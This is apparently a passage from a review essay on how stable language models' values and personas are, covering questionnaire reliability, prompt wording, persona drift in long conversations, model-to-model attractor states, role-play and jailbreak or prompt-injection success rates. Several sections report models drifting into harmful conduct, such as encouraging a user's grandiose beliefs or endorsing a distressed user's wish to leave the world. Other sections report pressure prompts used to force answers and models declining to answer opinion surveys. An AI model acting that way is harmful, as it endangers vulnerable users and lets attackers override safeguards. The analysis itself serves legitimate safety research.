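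Other results also suggest that order need not matter much. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the Big Five Inventory under 100 combinations of settings other than item order. With the items in their original order, the trait scores had standard deviations of 0.39 to 0.46. Using 100 random orders left that range almost the same and did not significantly change the averages. Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found that models told to play a persona gave stable descriptions of themselves. According to *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), the literature remains split between studies that find stable profiles and studies that find the questionnaires unreliable.

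### From single items to whole scales

Psychologists rarely draw conclusions from a single item. They average several items that measure the same trait, partly so that errors cancel. Each trait in the Short Dark Triad has nine items. If each answer has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.3$ and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{9}} = 0.1.$$

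So the result that sounds alarming for one item shifts the trait score by a tenth of a point, on a scale with a four-point range.

The errors may not be independent, however. If every pair of items has an error correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

With nine items, the standard deviation of the average is 0.13 if the errors have a correlation of 0.1, 0.18 if it is 0.3, and 0.22 if it is 0.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging doesn't help and the deviation stays at 0.3.

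PERSIST's design makes some correlation likely. If one ordering starts with "Most people can be manipulated" and the model agrees, that answer stays in the context as evidence about who is filling in the questionnaire and could raise agreement with all the later items on manipulation. Asking each item in a fresh conversation removes this cause, but a change to the instructions still affects every item at once.

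Scoring can cancel some shared errors. Questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "Is reserved" for extraversion, so a general tendency to agree raises some item scores and lowers others. A tendency to choose whatever sounds good doesn't cancel, because it raises agreement with flattering items and disagreement with unflattering ones. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found one component running through models' answers to many different items. How strongly an item was tied to this component depended partly on how socially desirable the item was and how much it concerned inner life. This component may not be what changes when someone reorders a questionnaire, but if it is, a trait average will be less steady than the figure of 0.1 implies.

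*The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) compared trait scores with the finer pattern of correlations among a model's answers. GPT-4o, by then an old model, filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as an American and as a Chinese-American. Trait scores held up better under reordering. They degraded by 21% when the item order was randomised, while the correlation patterns degraded by 42% when the orders didn't match. With a shared order, the correlation patterns recovered to 84%, above the 76% for trait scores. These percentages probably refer to how accurately a classifier could tell the two personas apart.

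The recovery also suggests that order has a systematic effect, since two runs in the same order show similar patterns. A tester who uses one fixed order for every model will therefore get cleaner comparisons, but they will all reflect the particular effects of that order.

Some of the instability may arise only when a model turns its internal state into a numerical answer. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses persona vectors to score traits from activations, and reports that these scores vary less than questionnaire scores when the wording or role-play changes. This is encouraging for measuring dispositions, but users receive the model's answers, not its activations, so a steady internal score is useful only if it predicts those answers.

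### How people compare

Tosato and colleagues say that humans, unlike models, describe themselves fairly consistently across contexts. They show human averages next to the models' scores, but they didn't give people the questionnaire in 250 orders. That test wouldn't work properly on people, because they would remember their answers.

A rough comparison is possible using human data on the IPIP-50, the kind of questionnaire Yuan used. It has ten items per trait, each on a five-point scale, as *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) describes. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) gives figures for 10,000 people. For extraversion, the total score had a standard deviation of 9.20 and a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items agree with one another, of 0.901. The usual formula for measurement error gives

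$$9.20 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.901} \approx 2.9$$

points on the total, or 0.29 per item on average. The other three traits reported give between 0.28 and 0.31. If the errors are independent, this corresponds to an error of about 0.9 on a single item, three times the 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues found alarming.

This doesn't show that models are steadier than people. Alpha counts any disagreement between items as error, even if the disagreement is stable. Someone who loves parties but hates attention will answer two extraversion items differently, both now and next month. The human figure of 0.9 therefore includes stable differences between items, while the model's 0.3 includes only changes in answers to the same item. Item-level retest error in people would be a fairer comparison. It should be smaller than 0.9, by an amount that depends on the items and the time between tests.

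On the same four traits, people's average scores have standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.92, so an error of 0.1 would seldom make a shy person look outgoing. Models with similar post-training may differ from one another much less than people do. If so, the same error could easily change their ranking.

### Political opinions and survey questions

Research on opinions has found larger effects. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis according to their views on 62 propositions. They asked the question in ten slightly different ways at temperature 0. The results are now dated because the two models in this experiment were GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral 7B.

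Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective" on a proposition, but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the proposition. For each model, the largest gap between scores under two wordings exceeded the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the test. Mistral gave contradictory answers across wordings on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23.

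Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass under every wording. This is consistent with *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which defends the test by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on many political questionnaires. A tester could therefore be fairly confident about the direction of a model's lean but have little idea of its size.

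Röttger and colleagues then removed the multiple-choice options and asked for texts that took a clear stance, such as blog posts and opinion pieces. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own prose. No proposition changed in the other direction. Random instability would have produced changes both ways, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged agreement. Trhlik and colleagues' later work with news articles and vlog scripts also shows that the task around a question affects the answer.

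In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, varied whether the models had to answer with an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the results by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. On a four-option question, 0.114 is about a third of the distance between adjacent options.

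Differences between countries are a less demanding benchmark than they sound, because a country's score is an average over many people whose disagreements mostly cancel. Two individuals from the same country may well differ by much more than 0.114. The result is a serious problem for claims that a model has, for example, German values, but less of a problem for judging whether the model strongly supports or opposes something.

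Khan and colleagues also tested choices that don't mention values. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which they preferred. Requiring models to give reasons before the rating changed the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. It changed the preference on acceptance of hierarchy by only 0.015, a difference that a single figure for a model's prompt sensitivity would hide.

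People are sensitive to such changes too, and Khan and colleagues chose several for that reason. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge decades of research on question wording in human surveys but say that models' instability is "clearly much more extreme". They may be right, especially about the models of 2024, but they didn't test the ten wordings on people.

### Forced choices and scoring

A common reply is that much of the apparent instability comes from the tests. The Political Compass has no neutral option, and models often didn't choose any of the four it offers. Röttger and colleagues gave it to ten models without instructing them to pick an option. Four never gave a valid response, and the most compliant gave one 76% of the time. In a sample of the invalid responses, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63% argued both sides. Most earlier studies had instructed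 models to choose. Röttger and colleagues also tried several such instructions, the strongest of which warned that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 then mostly complied, but GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers.

If a model's disposition is to stay neutral, forcing it to choose may measure something close to a tie-break. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the comparisons of human lives that Mazeika and colleagues had made famous. The model favoured lives in some of 11 countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

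Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the inequality was an artefact of the format, although they used a simpler method of analysis than Mazeika and colleagues. But the model's answers on the four-point scale weren't random, since they produced a ranking. Both results describe real dispositions. GPT-4o would treat the lives equally if the format allowed it, and would otherwise favour some countries. Which disposition matters depends on how the model is used. It can stay neutral when a user asks for its opinion, but not when a system relies on it to decide where to send the only ambulance. The ranking also shows the direction of a preference but little about its strength, and the choices between A and B that Trhlik and colleagues collected may have the same limitation.

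Scoring can create instability that isn't in the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six tests of knowledge and reasoning, each with 12 prompt templates. One standard way to score multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, and other methods search its reply for an exact match. Either can mark a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it unexpectedly. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

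This is strong evidence that crude scoring exaggerated prompt sensitivity in earlier research on accuracy, but it applies only partly to research on values. In PERSIST, the models replied with a single digit, and at most 0.35% of runs in any condition contained an invalid response, so misread answers can't explain the variation. A judge also can't mark an opinion as correct and can only classify its stance. Röttger and colleagues used a language model to do this in their open-ended test, with at least 99% accuracy against human labels, and GPT-3.5 still gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

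Even on factual questions, average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correctness depended on the template for 48% of the questions, though a small model like Gemma 2 was probably guessing at many of them. When a change of template turns about as many right answers wrong as wrong ones right, average accuracy barely moves, but a user who asks one question can still get a different answer.

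## Drift over the course of a conversation

The conversation before a question can also grow while the question's wording stays the same. Persona drift is a model's gradual movement, over the course of a conversation, away from the persona it began with. Much of the early research was about characters and rules that a system prompt imposed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One prompt might call for joy in every reply and the other for French. The researchers then replaced the other speaker's message in each round with a test question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the model answer that instead. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in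 French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other speaker's prompt, which it could only infer from that speaker's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now obsolete.

The proposed cause was attention decay, in which the system prompt gets a smaller share of each head's attention as the conversation grows. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, that share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's turn. If heads spread their attention evenly, the share would shrink smoothly with every token.

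Li and colleagues concede that they only observed attention and obedience declining together. They also tried a remedy that raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt for longer but was somewhat less accurate on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also worked. Strengthening a prompt would probably help no matter what had weakened it, so these results are weak evidence about the cause. Attention decay also doesn't explain why the model took on the other speaker's instructions. The Bayesian account of personas explains this a little better, since several rounds of joyful text are evidence that joyful text comes next.

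### Three outcomes under one name

Imagine a system prompt that tells a model to play a grumpy pirate. After fifty turns with a cheerful user, the grumpiness has gone. The model may have become a cheerful pirate by picking up the user's manner, or it may have gone back to being the polite assistant it would have been without the prompt. In another conversation, with no system prompt, a model that began as the polite assistant may end up telling a lonely user that it is conscious and that nobody else understands him. People call all of these drift, but they have different implications for values held in the weights:

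- *Loss of an instructed role* mostly concerns how well the model holds on to an instruction. It tells us little about the default persona until we know where the model went instead.
- *Return to the default persona* is evidence that the default is strong, because it reasserts itself against an instruction that is still in the context.
- *Departure from the default persona* is the outcome that counts against stable values, although even then the change may be one of tone.

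Following instructions seems to be a disposition that post-training installs, so a model that loses its assigned role has failed at something post-training was meant to make reliable. But a model could be bad at staying in character as a pirate and still be reliably honest.

### What happens to roles in newer models

Gonnermann-Müller tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played a person with strong, moderate or few symptoms of ADHD in 18-turn conversations with a neutral listener. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, and three language models rated the conversation on a matching observer scale. Between turns 6 and 18, the strong-symptom persona's self-ratings rose by 0.2 points while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. For the moderate persona, self-ratings didn't change and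 observers' ratings fell by 2.4. Observers' ratings of the strong-symptom persona fell most for GPT 5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude (1.6).

In a separate experiment with single narratives, observers gave the strong-symptom persona about 20 points and models without a persona about 2, so a fall of 3.5 points is roughly a fifth of that gap. The latest turns may have changed more, because observers rated the whole conversation up to that point. If their ratings averaged over its parts and the decline was steady, the last six turns would be about 7 points below the first six. The decline is consistent with a return to the default, but it may also occur because a neutral listener gives the speaker fewer and fewer occasions to show symptoms.

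A model can keep its self-ratings steady by using the instructions that are still in its context. Even without a persona, the models rated themselves at 14.7 on average, far higher than observers rated them. A questionnaire repeated during a conversation can therefore miss drift that a reader of the transcript would notice.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play patients from five published cases and fill in a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. Across 50 separate runs, the standard deviation was only 2–4% of the mean for five of the six models, and 30% of the item and condition combinations produced the same score every time. Over nine exchanges with a neutral interviewer, however, the role grew stronger in four of the five models in that experiment, which rated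 themselves as steadily more ill, by 0.08 to 0.22 points.

These findings are compatible because the scores varied so little between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.2) that even a tiny shift within a conversation stood out. The shift also made the portrayals less accurate. The models, though consistent, already overstated the patients' severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average, and the mildest patient, whose real score was 2.64, scored between 4.08 and 5.37 when the models played the role.

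*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) provides better evidence of a return to the default. It followed a Gemini, a GPT and a DeepSeek model over 100 turns and found that sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold ones became warmer. Random drift could also produce these changes, so the study compared each persona with the same model's default behaviour and found that the difference shrank over the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that earlier research also found that models stop following a user's constraints and revert to their default patterns.

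Software faults cause some apparent drift. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines long-running agents whose software resumed a session without restoring the system prompt. The agent's identity reverted even though the conversation still contained the persona. A description in the system prompt therefore seems to help maintain an identity in a way that the same character's presence in the conversation does not. Someone who saw only the transcript might mistakenly attribute the change to the conversation's length.

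### Leaving the default persona

Lu and colleagues ran their three open-weight models without a system prompt to look for departures from the default persona. Three frontier models of 2025 (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took turns playing the users. The researchers wrote five user characters for each of four kinds of conversation and had Kimi K2 generate 20 topics per character, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. They measured how far the activations of each reply lay along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default persona from the average of the other roles.

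Conversations about coding and writing stayed close to the default. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved far from it in all three models and with all three simulated users. These trajectories are averages over many conversations, so a single conversation may move much less smoothly.

The researchers next tried to predict each reply's position from the user message just before it, using 15,000 messages. The message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the default. Models moved away from it when users disclosed distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, demanded descriptions of the model's experience, or pressed the model to reflect on itself ("You're still hedging", one message began).

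The low figure for change isn't a sign of hidden momentum, because it can arise even when the model carries nothing over from earlier turns. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is noise, and the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.5. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variance in the change. So much of the drift in these conversations may have come from changes in the user's messages. This fits rather badly with the villain example, where evidence accumulated turn by turn. It doesn't settle the matter, however, because the simulated users were responding to the model, and each could have pushed the other further. One test would be to send the twelfth message of a philosophical conversation to a model at the start of a new one.

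### Distance from the default and harmful answers

A user who asks for rougher and more ironic prose presumably wants the model to leave its usual voice, so distance along the axis isn't misbehaviour in itself. To test whether it makes misbehaviour more likely, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions and measured the model's position after its answer. They then asked 440 harmful questions after each of these openings. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. At greater distances from that end, the rate depended on the character the model was playing. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far away.

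A role prompt in the opening turn had moved these models. The evidence about harm from gradual departures consists of individual cases. Qwen 3 32B at first hedged about its consciousness, but as a simulated user kept pressing, it began calling him a pioneer and dismissed his family's concern. Llama 3.3 70B began a conversation with a distressed user cautiously and ended by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. These cases are alarming and prove that such departures can happen without a jailbreak, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

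The researchers could prevent these particular departures with a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the activation vector at some layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ is a threshold, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the activations extend 2 units toward the assistant, the formula adds 3 units, but if they extend 7, it leaves them unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the default persona's average and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

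Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit them (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%). A model that had given harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still do so for about a third of them. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall. Since the researchers picked the best of many settings using the same kinds of prompts and tests, the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. When they applied capping and replayed the user's messages from the cases above, Qwen again hedged about its consciousness, and Llama recognised the signs of distress.

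Capping doesn't change the weights, so the model must still have been capable of the safer dispositions after it drifted. Ordinary requests can also restore those dispositions. Qwen, for example, had agreed to play a broker of inside information and was consistently answering unethical questions. After a series of requests for explanations and practical advice, its activations returned to the default range, and it refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the runs.

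### Long coding sessions with frontier models

Measuring position on the Assistant Axis requires access to a model's activations. Outsiders don't have this for most frontier models, so they have to judge drift from what the model writes. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 57 real sessions donated by users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points, the researchers copied the context, asked a model an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later tests. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's manner.

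Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after material from one session of 9,643 agent steps than after the filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models are not always steadier. In a later test, in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1.

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models close to the default. This needn't conflict with Ding and colleagues' results, because Lu and colleagues measured replies to requests about code, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" If the latest message influences the reply most, a request about code will tend to produce an assistant-like reply, while any change in the model's manner can show in its reply to a personal question.

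"Drift" may be a misleading word for what happened in these sessions, because the gap was already there a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. The agents summarised their earlier work 169 times to save space, and this changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average. Most tests gave the model a window of about 30,000 characters, which might have hidden a slow build-up, but a repetition with untruncated sessions showed the same pattern. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects to the real history. Real work of this kind apparently changes a model's manner early on, and the change doesn't grow as the work continues.

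The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5. Judges from five model families disagreed even about the gap's direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale, but they agreed better about which models changed more than others. Another complication is that all 23 models read a session in which Claude had done the work, so the non-Claude models were continuing a transcript written by another model.

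After filler, a typical answer to the question about programming languages was that the model had no preferences, but after the session it was Python. The scoring counts this as a departure from the default, though a developer who wanted frank answers might not see it that way. The models still identified themselves correctly, and a stated liking for Python is hardly a change of values. Ding and colleagues say that they measure manner, not an underlying persona. They could restore the default manner with a reminder of about 78 tokens, which isn't surprising, since the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences.

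### Statements and actions after debate and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested moral and political positions more directly. They define a belief shift as a difference between a model's answers to a question $x$ with no earlier context and its answers after some context $c$:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c).$$

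They apply the same definition to actions. By this definition a belief can shift while the weights stay exactly the same.

In the debates, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds, and in the persuasion tests, one model tried to persuade the other. Both used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the reading tests, models read up to 80,000 words by authors with a political leaning, and in the research tests, they gathered material themselves. Both used 51 political questions. To test actions, the model was given a task in which its choice of tool implied a position. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on information.

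| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
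| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Persuasion changed many more answers than reading did, but the questions also differed, so persuasion may not explain the whole gap. In debate, GPT-5 changed its statements more than its actions, while Claude did the reverse, so someone who checked only Claude's statements would have underestimated how much its actions changed. Under persuasion, statements changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

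Some of these answers would have changed without any context. A model that picks the same side 80% of the time will give opposite answers in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of independent pairs. That is higher than most of the figures in the table, so the smaller ones are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model gives the same answer when asked again. GPT-5's 72.7% is well above the 50% that random choice between two options would produce. Its agreement moved by about 29 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, so its reversals were probably moderate in many cases.

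A change after a debate may also be a reasonable response to an argument, and a model that could never change its answer to a moral dilemma would have a different fault. The changes after reading are harder to defend this way. Geng and colleagues took a few conservative texts and hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. On a small set of questions, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time, the same rate as with the full text. The rate was also 90% when it read only those 200 sentences, so either the relevant passages or the general outlook of the rest seems to have been enough. Hiding the sentences reduced DeepSeek's rate from 16.7% to 6.7%. If a model changes its view on abortion because it has been reading a conservative author on another subject, it is responding more to the author's general outlook than to any reason it has been given.

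### Models that talk to each other

When both speakers are models, no human brings the conversation back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or another model. Most were small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers converted each message into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which leaves mainly differences in style and approach. When models debated their own copies, different models' conversations started in the same region and then moved apart, each toward a region particular to that model. The researchers call these regions attractors, after the states that physical systems settle into.

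One of their statistics looks stronger than it is. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages, and the researchers take any value above 1 as a sign that the models end up in separate places. But if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of two groups of messages and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are their spreads, this ratio equals

$$1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}.$$

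The score can never be below 1, and two models with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2. Half of the eight reported scores are below 2. Better evidence for attractors is that repeated runs ended in similar regions, and that models still separated when the researchers told them to discuss a topic without taking sides.

Ko and Geiping also recount an extreme case that Anthropic described in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols with almost no words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used. This behavior is far from the default persona, but it happened so regularly that it must count as a disposition of those weights, one that appears only when the model is left to talk with a copy of itself.

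In debates between different models, one model often influenced the other more. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, more than it picked up theirs, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. How far a model drifts in such a conversation therefore depends on its partner's weights as well as its own.

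## Instructed roles and jailbreaks

An instruction to play a role can change a model's answers immediately, without any drift. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much such instructions change moral judgements. They gave 15 models 100 character descriptions and the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models answered in character, one question at a time, with a rating from 0 to 5. The researchers repeated each combination of role and question ten times at temperature 0.1.

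The repetitions make it possible to separate two kinds of variation. Let $\mu_{pq}$ and $\sigma_{pq}$ be the mean and standard deviation of a model's ratings when it plays persona $p$ and answers question $q$. Then

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average variation within a role and $S$ is the average variation between roles. Costa and colleagues call $S$ "moral susceptibility" and $1/\bar\sigma$ "moral robustness". The second name can mislead. A model that turned into a bigot on request and gave the same bigoted ratings all ten times would score as extremely robust, because the score measures how repeatable the answers are and not how well the model resists the role.

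| Family | Models | Variation within a role (points) | Variation between roles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

If nine ratings out of ten agree and the other is one point away, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's average standard deviation is what we'd see if nearly every set of ten ratings had one such exception, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is what we'd see if only one set in 34 did. Although Claude's ratings were much more consistent, roles moved them about as far as they moved Grok 4's (0.75 and 0.77 points), so Claude was no more reluctant to take on a role.

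Model family accounts for 96% of the differences in repeatability, measured on a logarithmic scale. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines repeatability. They attribute how far roles move a model to pretraining, because the families differ little on that measure. Both inferences are plausible but hard to establish from 15 models, because companies also differ in their pretraining. The low temperature also magnifies small differences in how strongly the models prefer one rating to the next.

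Variation between roles is weak evidence against a model having values of its own, since a model playing a character who reveres authority should rate authority highly. A more interesting result is that answers about fairness varied less between roles than answers to the whole questionnaire did in all 15 models, and answers about care did so in 13. This could reflect something the models keep in every role, or just that most of the characters care about fairness. Costa and colleagues also dropped the few roles in which a model persistently refused to give at least one rating, although a model's own values would be easiest to see in those refusals.

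### From a successful jailbreak to a missing value

The stakes are higher when an answer would help someone do harm. Jailbreaks lead some people to a strong conclusion: someone got the model to help, so it never had the value, only a habit of refusing. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A model that valued not harming people would refuse to help a poisoner in every context.
2. In some context, this model helps.
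3. So this model doesn't value not harming people.

The first premise is false if values are dispositions, which come in degrees. Everyone would fail a test that allowed no exceptions. An exception counts more against a value the more of the pattern it removes.

Some jailbreaks may succeed without weakening the model's values. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner send a model the same question about the lethal dose of a drug. The contexts are identical, so the model must give both of them the same distribution of answers. If it sometimes helps the nurse, it will sometimes help the poisoner, however much it values life. It can rule this out only by always refusing both. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, but that wouldn't show that it had good values. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces a safety index that combines refusals of harmful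 requests, including under common adversarial techniques, with willingness to answer harmless ones.

### What a long search finds

Even a very reliable disposition will fail eventually if someone tries often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 5{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$, so the attacker is almost certain to succeed even though the model refuses 99.9% of the time. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 693 attempts. To keep the chance of any success in 5,000 attempts below 1%, the model could fail at most about once in 500,000 attempts. We would call a person who failed once in 1,000 times extremely dependable, so we learn little from a successful jailbreak until we know how many attempts it took.

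An attacker can send each retry to an identical copy of the model that has no record of the failed attempts. Nobody could search a person this way, because the person would remember them. Fixed weights also let the attacker reuse what works, because they give the same distribution of outputs for the same context. A text that reliably overrides the behaviour developers want will keep doing so on every copy until the developer changes the model or adds a filter.

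But assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

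The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If 40% of the scenarios were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 7.8% chance of success, the three figures would be 4.7%, 33% and 60%, which is close to what happened. These numbers are only an illustration, but whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios, putting the average chance into the formula overstates how fast successes accumulate. Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, since their later attempts are better than their first.

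### Figures from the 2026 system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table below draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and companion post. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, The Decoder in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the technology site VentureBeat.

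| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Share of requests refused in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | 91.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Injection succeeds within 15 attempts, Gray Swan benchmark | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injection succeeds at the first attempt / within 15, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% / 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 0.5% / 5.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injection succeeds against a browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
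| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection succeeds in a restricted coding setting, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection succeeds when the model operates a graphical interface, first attempt / within 200, no safeguards | 17.8% / 78.6% |

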